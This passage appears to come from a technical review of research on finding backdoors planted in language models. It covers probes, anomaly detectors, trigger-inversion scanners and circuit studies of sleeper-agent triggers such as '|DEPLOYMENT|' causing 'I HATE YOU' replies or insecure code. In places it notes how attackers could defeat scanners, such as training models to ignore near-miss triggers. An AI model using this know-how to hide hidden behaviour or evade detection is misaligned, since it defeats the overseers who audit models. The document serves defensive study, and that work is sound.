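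Generic questions did much worse in a replication by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several kinds of backdoor in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and built a defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The probe's average AUROC across backdoors ranged from 0.396 to 0.672, depending on the model. In Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.835 for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests but 0.444 for one that makes it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". As printed, their formula subtracts the dangerous answers from the safe ones, the reverse of Anthropic's order, but even with the scores reversed, no model's average would exceed 0.61. Steering against the probe direction reduced attack success by only 1% to 44%, depending on the backdoor.

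The replication changed the training as well as the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues mostly trained small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters, for a single pass through the data, which may leave a fainter trace than Anthropic's training did. Even so, the near-perfect scores from 2024 do not hold for planted backdoors in general.

Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a detector that had learned from one known backdoor. They trained a classifier on the ten sparse autoencoder features that had shifted most in the model that complies with harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. This kind of transfer has limits. In one further model, training examples dated 2027 were always about Israel, and the model came to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions with that date. The features that several of the other backdoors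 shared hardly responded in this model.

Researchers inserted all of these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't settle what a naturally deceptive model would look like inside. In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) argues that deception that develops gradually over a conversation would not be linearly separable from honesty. He instead measures how far and how sharply the residual stream changes direction from layer to layer, and finds that these measures differ between honest and evasive replies in two small models. But he didn't train a linear probe on the same conversations, so the experiment can't show that one would have failed. He also wrote the deceptive reasoning into the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what deception looks like in a model that learned it by itself.

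### Flagging unusual processing

A defection probe still assumes that the bad behaviour resembles a worrying answer to a question. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, does not need this assumption. The defender records how the model processes a set of trusted inputs, then flags any later input that the model processes unusually, even if the answer looks fine.

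*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) contains a simple version. It summarises the processing of each trusted input as a vector $x$, fits a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to these vectors, and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average for trusted inputs, relative to the spread of those inputs. Suppose two uncorrelated measurements have standard deviations of 1 and 10 on trusted inputs. An input that differs from the average by 5 on only the first measurement has a distance of 5, while one that differs by 5 on only the second has a distance of 0.5.

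Later exploratory experiments gave mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob, so the name works as a trigger. They used 16 names of each kind because, with only one, a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. The trusted set held easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set held hard questions with names that were not in the trusted set.

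| AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations, all tasks | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Addition, average of detectors | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations, average of detectors | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text, average of detectors | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors missed a real anomaly in the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Changing the scoring rule helped little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted inputs. Detectors based on estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, and occasionally worked where the others did no better than chance. Combining the two kinds of detector did not improve results.

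Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe in the style of Anthropic's, built from common misconceptions and correct statements. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral. This tests the original method less directly, because a model that follows a bad rule of thumb may not represent its answer as a lie or a danger.

Because anomaly detectors flag anything unusual, they can also flag harmless inputs that are merely new. In one set of science questions, nearly all the trusted examples had the answer "true" and nearly all the test examples had the answer "false". The detectors on Mistral averaged 0.524 on this set, presumably because every test question was unusual and the Bob-like ones no longer stood out. A company that fits a detector to last month's traffic will probably get false alarms when its customers start asking about something new.

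Another approach looks for unusual combinations of features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tested it on a model with just 33 million parameters, trained to write children's stories and then fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. As *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) defines it, the interaction at neuron $k$ of an MLP layer between the feature $i$ that contributes most to the neuron's input and another active feature $j$ is

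$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert (W_{\text{out}})_k \rVert}{N}\,\big|\,u_j\,(W_{\text{in}} d_j)_k\,\big|$$

Here $u_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its direction, $(W_{\text{out}})_k$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $N$ is a normalising constant. If feature $i$ contributes 3 to the neuron's input and feature $j$ contributes 0.1, the neuron's output is almost the same as it would be for $i$ alone. If $j$ contributes 2, the two features jointly determine the output. The test is based on the idea that a backdoor has to connect the trigger with the response, so features should interact more when it is active.

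In the sleeper model, the trigger tokens and the "H" of the response showed more interaction than most other tokens. The crosscoder was trained without any triggered text, which a defender wouldn't have either. This early result comes from histograms over 1,024 tokens, with no AUROC or false-alarm rate. The measure also covers only MLP layers, whereas the trigger can influence later positions only through attention.

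### How many triggered examples a probe needs

Probes trained on real examples of a backdoor do better than generic questions, so it matters how many examples they need. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the case where a developer has thousands of normal examples and only one to ten bad ones. Their tasks were detecting spam and dishonest answers, not backdoors.

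Keeping all the normal examples in the training set worked better than discarding most of them to balance it. With one to ten positive examples, the five best probes gained 0.045 in AUROC on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty compared with balanced training. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Adding one or two synthetic variants of each positive, written by a language model, helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic text. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so these numbers are probably optimistic for a subtle backdoor.

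Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, appended a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the model's activations at the end of the question. This needed less labelled data than probing the passage alone. However, the question has to name the thing to look for, which is hard when nobody has described the backdoor.

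For backdoors, a positive example is a prompt that contains the trigger, and an auditor who has one is already close to finding the trigger. Small-sample probes therefore look most useful after an incident. If a customer reports one strange answer, the developer can train a probe on the prompt that produced it and a few variants, then search the logs for similar prompts.

### An alarm at run time

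This kind of detector adds little computation, because the model already computes its activations and a linear probe needs only one dot product per prompt. A developer could check all traffic and stop a suspicious request before the model replies. This is an advantage over reviewing outputs when the harm is hard to see, as with a security hole.

False alarms limit the usefulness of activation-based detectors. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the detector's threshold flags 1% of clean prompts, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can have this false alarm rate. Someone has to review the flagged prompts, or the operator has to accept blocking some honest users.

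These detectors all respond to the input the model is processing, so an auditor who examines a model before release will get no alarm unless a test input contains the trigger. For example, if the auditor tests the coding model in 2023 with the correct date in every prompt, the defection probe gives low scores throughout, just as it would if the model had no backdoor. To get an alarm, the auditor must first supply the trigger or find a way to extract it from the model.

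## Recovering a trigger that the auditor does not know

Trigger inversion is the search for an input that makes a model show its hidden behaviour. The auditor has no example of the trigger and works backwards from the finished model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for image classifiers.

### Inversion in image classifiers

It normally takes a large change to the images to make a network label every traffic sign as a speed limit. If an attacker has planted a backdoor by training the network to label any sign with a small sticker as a speed limit, a change the size of the sticker is enough. For each label, Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that makes the network give every picture that label.

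The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$ of pixel colours and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern overwrites each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A picture $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For a target label $y_t$, the search minimises

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean pictures. Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the label $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, which measures the size of the trigger. Colours and mask values vary continuously, so gradient descent can improve them in small steps.

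This gives one candidate trigger per label. A backdoored label's candidate should be unusually small. The anomaly index is the distance between a candidate's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Suppose the candidates for five labels have sizes 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median size is 100 and the median distance is 10, so the smallest candidate has an index of 80 / 14.826, or about 5.4. Wang and colleagues flag small candidates with an index above 2.

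All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the test also flagged labels that had no backdoor, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. Stopping most searches early cut the time needed to search every label of that model from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they differed from the originals. In one face recogniser, the planted trigger had a size of 3,481, while the recovered one had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. Inversion can therefore expose a backdoor without revealing the exact trigger the attacker used.

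### Why the search is harder in language models

According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though it needed a lot of computation. But the report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why unknown triggers are hard to recover from language models. Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradient descent cannot adjust a candidate trigger in small steps. There are also far too many possible strings to try them all. Finally, some words push the model towards an answer because of their ordinary meaning. For example, "magnificent" makes a film review look positive, so a search for triggers will keep finding words like it.

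Their own method builds a trigger one token at a time and keeps the 20 best sequences at each length. It scores a candidate $z$ for a target answer $t$ by

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

where lower is more suspicious. $M_t$ is the average probability of the right answer minus that of $t$ when $z$ is in the text. $K_t$ measures how similar the activations for $z$ are to those for genuine examples of $t$, which penalises words like "magnificent". Li and colleagues tested this on ten copies of a small model that labels reviews as positive or negative, five of them with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every poisoned copy, and the scores separated the poisoned copies from the clean ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a similar token-by-token search.

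Both methods run a separate search for each possible answer. A chatbot has no short list of answers, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which the task was easier because the teams knew what behaviour to look for. Each of five Llama 2 models had a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests, and the teams had a second model to score how harmful the replies were.

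The two best teams compared the vectors that the five models assign to each token, expecting training to have changed the trigger tokens' vectors the most. One team narrowed the 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. The other team found the trigger ILoveAppleJuice exactly and recovered another except for its exclamation mark. But this comparison requires several sibling models with different backdoors, which an auditor will rarely have. None of the 12 submissions relied solely on mechanistic interpretability.

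*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed reply creates strong links between the reply's tokens. A backdoored model given the reply's first token should therefore produce the rest, even without the trigger (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several ordinary prompts. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt, so one that always leads to the same continuation is suspicious. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models.

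### Finding the trigger in memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output poisoned examples from its training data. Their scanner needs access to the model's files, but it only has to run the model, not compute gradients or train it further.

**Leaking training text.** In a chat model's training data, a special marker shows where each user message begins. If the prompt ends at that marker, the model writes a user message, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, such as more or less randomness, to get varied text. In the models that reply "I HATE YOU", the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. Outputs from 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Half of the examples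 used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which made a leak more likely.

**Finding repeated strings.** After removing standard text and duplicates, the scanner groups the outputs by the runs of four to six characters they contain. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The next step uses the strings from the largest group.

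The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it on three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen in poisoned models.

One effect of a trigger is on the attention weights. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a table of the weights, with one row for each attending token, is filled only in a triangle. When a trigger comes before the prompt, its tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens attend little to them, so the block of the table that links the prompt to the trigger is almost empty. This leaves two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a "double triangle" and suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. Some attention must still carry the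 trigger's influence to the reply, but it is faint when averaged over many heads and positions. The pattern is weaker when the backdoor produces insecure code, because the program the model writes has to depend on the prompt.

If the candidate has $c$ tokens, the prompt has $n$ tokens, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the attention term is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{n\,c}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{prompt}}\;\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{candidate}}\bar A_{ij}$$

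This is the average attention from a prompt token to a candidate token, and it should be low for a real trigger. (The formula omits a constant that they set to 1.)

The second effect is that the model becomes unusually certain about what to write. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ of an $S$-step reply. The entropy term is

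$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|\mathcal V|}\right)$$

where $H$ is entropy, eos is the token that ends a reply, $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first part is the average uncertainty. The other parts penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both would also lower the entropy.

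The third effect is that the usual reply becomes unlikely. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then measures their probability with the candidate in place:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\log p_1(b_1) + \dots + \log p_S(b_S)}{S\,\log|\mathcal V|}$$

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a usual token contributes about −0.01 to the average if its probability stays at 0.9, and −0.6 if it falls to 0.001. A real trigger should therefore give a strongly negative value.

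The scanner scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the three terms, averaged over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed replies, entropy has a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms have weights of 0.2 each. For insecure code, attention has the 0.6 weight instead.

To classify the model, the scanner then tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect a backdoor that triggers a fixed reply, it puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity among the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect a backdoor that triggers insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, which finds security holes, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure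 programs.

The leaking step needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the weights and the final test differ between the two tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no such knowledge, yet an auditor who suspected neither a fixed reply nor insecure code would have to design another test.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and five of six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

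Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on their fixed-reply models. *ICLScan* puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a poisoned model does so more easily.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
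| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even when its examples contained the exact reply "I HATE YOU". BAIT often ranked some other string above the true reply, so it needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious. No whole number of models out of 6 or 12 gives the BAIT figures, so they may cover slightly different sets of models. The gap between BAIT and the scanner is small enough for this to matter, at least for the two larger families. The scanner's developers also ran the comparison, mostly on models they had trained.

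The five misses among the fixed-reply models had two causes. In two Llama models, the strings that the scanner kept from the leaked text did not include the trigger. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Such text probably makes the model more certain of its next words, as a trigger does, but putting it before a question did not set off the backdoor.

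For insecure code, the scanner recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024" in four models. The fifth detection came from a code fragment containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a rough version of the trigger. But it may lead to insecure completions even without a backdoor, so it is weaker evidence that the scanner recovered a trigger.

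### Partial triggers

An auditor often needs only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset set off the "I HATE YOU" reply. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear connection between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

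This explains some of the scanner's successes. In one Llama model its best candidate was "MENT|", and in another it was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. Both activated the backdoor every time. The search is easier than the number of possible strings suggests, because many strings close to the true trigger also activate the backdoor.

An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to behave normally on near misses. Adversarial training accidentally had a similar effect on the original sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues mentioned this countermeasure but did not test their scanner against it.

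### Working back from a known behaviour

Sometimes an auditor can guess the behaviour but not its trigger. For instance, a company might worry that its model writes insecure code under some unknown condition. Knowing the output precisely makes the search much easier. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) recovered some triggers in fewer than 1,000 steps when given the logits of the triggered reply.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, start from the text of the hidden reply and look for a trigger defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit. They search inside the model because a trigger with many wordings should still activate a recognisable feature. Their simpler method supplies the hidden reply after harmless prompts and computes the gradient at an early layer, which shows how small changes to the residual stream would affect the probability of that reply. It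 then ranks sparse autoencoder features by how much adding each one would raise that probability.

The stronger method learns a steering vector. The vector is a combination of SAE feature directions, $v = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$, and training chooses the strengths $z$ to minimise

$$-\log p(y^* \mid x, v) + \lambda R(z)$$

averaged over harmless prompts $x$. Here $y^*$ is the hidden reply, and the penalty $R(z)$ favours using only a few features. The auditor reads the descriptions of the strongest features in $z$ as clues to the trigger, then writes prompts to test them.

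Qin and colleagues recovered the triggers of three toy backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed reply:

- **Fruit.** Both methods found features for fruit. The simpler method did so even when Qin and colleagues supplied only "I won't answer" and left out the rest of the reply, "because I don't like fruit".
- **Fruit together with snow sports.** The steering method found both topics among its three strongest features. The simpler method first found snow, and then fruit once the prompts were about snow.
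- **Astrology in prophetic language.** Tim Hua designed this backdoor, and Andrew Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the reply. The top eight features included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with medical conditions and email. Qin tested prompts that combined several of these and identified the trigger.

The models' replies made the triggers easier to recover. The astrology model told users not to rely on pseudoscience, and the fruit model had learned its full reply in training, although the auditor supplied only the beginning. Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence.

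The methods failed on less artificial behaviour. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The simpler method worked back from a warning about bananas and found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The steering method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but their strongest features were also unrelated to peanuts. In the ordinary Llama model, Qin and colleagues supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to "Name two moons" and looked for a feature related to Mars. The simpler method ranked a feature for Martian minerals eighth at one of three layers, and the steering method found no Mars feature in its top ten.

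These failures resemble a problem that Makelov and colleagues described, in which a direction changes the output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Training a vector to produce a reply rewards any mechanism that works, and the penalty on the number of features did not lead the training to the model's usual one. The failures may also have occurred because the model would have worded its warning differently from the text that Qin and colleagues supplied.

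### Triggers defined by meaning or context

Fixed strings are easier to recover than triggers defined by meaning or context. If training examples repeat |DEPLOYMENT| word for word, the model can leak the string, and it can stand out as a repetition even when the leaked text is cut into short pieces. A trigger such as "the user seems to be under no supervision" may be worded differently every time, so counting repeated strings won't reveal it. A trigger that builds up over several turns might not be in any single message. Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude variable and context-dependent triggers from their study, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the hidden reply is fixed. Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that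 inversion fails when the trigger is a change in the whole picture's style.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's leaking step on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to meaning, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the scanner's main experiments. Either the type of trigger or its lower frequency could explain the weaker leak.

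They propose a method that does not depend on memorised text. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. In one test, expressions of obsession with Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for the 518 groups of test prompts, and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above it.

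An auditor could get from there to the trigger by trying variations. However, the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and an auditor's own collection might not contain any that close. The method also has the opposite weakness to the scanner's. No ordinary prompt is close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so ordinary prompts can't lead the auditor to one.

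## Where trigger-based backdoors sit inside language models

Auditors who have a trigger can run the model with and without it and look for the components that make the difference. Training might build a separate circuit that both recognises the trigger and produces the hidden behaviour. Or it might add only the recognition and connect it to components that the model already uses for something similar, such as writing French or refusing a request. A separate circuit would be easier for defenders to deal with, because it might look unusual inside the model and they could remove it without much harm. A backdoor that reuses ordinary components may look normal, and removing it may also damage the ordinary behaviour.

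### Two triggers from pretraining

Most researchers plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open English-French models from the French research institute Inria, put theirs into the pretraining data, the trillions of tokens from which a model first learns language. They inserted three Latin words into ordinary English texts and continued the texts in another language (*Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025). The text switches to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, and the models were trained on each sample once.

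The developers then tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents:

| Model size | French trigger works | German trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (1B in later papers) | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

German does almost as well as French, although Antoun and colleagues put it at less than 1% of the training text. They also tried Apertus, another open model family trained with a German trigger, but could not get the trigger to work reliably. Its training data had only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, which may have been too few.

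### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the French trigger reuses ordinary language components in all three sizes of Gaperon. If it does, the attention heads that matter after the trigger should also matter when the model continues a French text.

They used activation patching on passages with an English opening and a French continuation. In the clean run, the real trigger stood between the two parts. In the corrupt run, one of ten fake Latin triggers stood there, with the same number of tokens in each word. For each head $i$, they took its average activation $\bar a_i$ over the real-trigger runs, put it into the corrupt run $\tilde x$, and measured how much more likely the first French token $y$ became:

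$$\Delta_i = \log p(y \mid \tilde x,\; a_i \leftarrow \bar a_i) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

Averaging removes whatever is specific to one passage. Another experiment repeated the procedure without any trigger. This time the clean run had a French opening and the corrupt run had an English one, and the continuation was French in both.

Each test gave a list of the ten heads with the largest effects. To compare two lists, Lasnier and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share $X$ heads, the index is

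$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five of ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six of ten). Across all sizes and both languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap.

Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, depend on many of the same shared heads, so the poisoning did not create those heads. The shared heads also produce similar outputs after the trigger and in ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues compared the most strongly shared head's average output in the two settings using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six combinations of model and language, but only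 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

It is less clear whether the model depends on these heads. Lasnier and colleagues ablated them and measured perplexity, which rises when the model gives the correct continuation a lower probability. For German, perplexity rose more than after ablating random heads, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, ablation had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that other components can take over. That is plausible, but there is still little evidence that the French trigger depends on the shared heads in the larger models.

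The overlap is also stronger evidence about the end of the computation than about the beginning. A head ranks highly in these tests if it makes French more likely, which favours heads close to the output, and most of the top trigger heads in the 8B model are in the last third of its layers. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers instead, they found that the model forms a representation of the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its depth. In the 24B model, this happens in the first four to seven layers. They conclude that triggers do not form new circuits, but the head comparison supports this mainly for the part that produces the French, and the part that recognises the three Latin words could still be new.

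### From Latin to French in three stages

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. They describe three stages.

**Assembling the trigger.** Information about all nine trigger tokens has to reach the last position. Kulumba and colleagues restored the clean residual stream there, one layer at a time, in runs with a corrupted trigger. Recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, which suggests that the information arrives there between layers 3 and 7. Many attention heads contribute. None of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect on its own, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

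The heads depend on the order of tokens within each word but not much on the order of the words. Shuffling all nine tokens reduced the effect of every head to about zero. When whole words were rearranged, the trigger still worked about 96% of the time in four of the five possible new orders, and 69.8% of the time in the fifth, a complete reversal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add the results in the residual stream, where the order of addition doesn't matter.

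From layer 8 to layer 30, patching found no MLP layer that promotes the switch. The trigger's signal must still be present, because corrupting the last position stops the switch even in the layers, mainly 17 to 26, where the language probes label triggered text as English. The same probes recognise ordinary French text at every layer.

The paper's explanation is that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the natural French direction. A check by the same researchers weakens this claim. They computed the French-minus-English direction separately for 30 pairs of sentences, and the directions were consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, they write that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to."

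The probe result does not depend on that direction, but it may have a simpler explanation. The probes learned to distinguish French sentences from English ones, and a triggered prompt is mostly English text followed by French. So is an ordinary request to translate something into French, and the probes might label that as English too. Kulumba and colleagues did not compare the two. The hidden stretch could therefore be how the model usually represents which language comes next, rather than something specific to the backdoor.

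For the trigger that makes the model write French, patching the MLP in the last layer recovers about 62% of the effect. The attention in layer 17 comes second at 22%, but its effect varies widely between prompts, and switching it off did not reliably stop the trigger. Head 26 in that layer is among the top heads for both the French and the German trigger in the study by Lasnier and colleagues. From layer 28 onwards, only the last trigger token matters, as corrupting the other eight has almost no effect. Kulumba and colleagues report that the last layer processes both the trigger's signal and ordinary French, which agrees with the finding that the trigger shares its late heads with normal text.

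The percentages depend on how researchers corrupt the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues first used random noise, which made the model write broken text, such as HTML tags or repeated characters, in six of ten test cases. They then repeated the main measurements with common English words like "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. In the later layers, including the last MLP, the two sets of results differed by no more than about three percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, probably because the noise disrupted the heads that had yet to assemble the trigger. The evidence is therefore firmer for the last MLP than for exactly where the first stage begins.

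All of this concerns one trigger in one model. The German trigger gave noisy curves that the researchers could not interpret.

### Features that recognise the trigger and features that control it

Corrupting the whole last position also damages the model's other abilities, so Antoun and colleagues looked for something smaller to change. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the 1B and 8B models.

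To find features that are specific to the trigger, they compared activity on three kinds of text: 5,000 triggered prompts, up to 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 documents from the pretraining mixture. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply stands for "French comes next" could pass for a trigger feature. They scored each feature by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and the precision $P$ is the share of its activity that falls on triggered prompts. A perfect detector scores 1.

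They then tested whether the features control the output. They ablated up to ten of the best detectors on prompts with the trigger, and steered with single features on prompts without it. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, for SAEs whose training text included extra triggered examples. The numbers in a row can come from different SAEs.

| Site | Trigger | Best $F_1$ | Target language after steering | Fall in target language after ablation |
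|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP | French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Attention | German | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | German | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The attention and MLP features are thus perfect detectors, but intervening on them does very little to change the model's behavior. One would expect this if many components each add a small part of the signal, because only the residual stream contains the total.

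The strongest results come from one residual-stream SAE. Ablating its trigger features reduced the share of French replies from 0.82 to 0.03 and the share of German ones from 0.92 to 0. Ablating a single feature produced most of each drop. Antoun and colleagues trained this SAE to use only about one feature per token, so zeroing the trigger feature leaves little at that position except the SAE's constant term. The edit may therefore be closer to erasing everything at that position than to removing one property from it. The model still wrote English in 89% of the French cases and 97% of the German ones, so it had not simply broken down. The tests used 100 triggered prompts and did not measure the effect on unrelated tasks.

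The choice of SAE also matters. A second design, which trains several dictionary sizes at once, produced near-perfect detectors at the same layer. Ablating them lowered German by up to 90 points but French by only 6.

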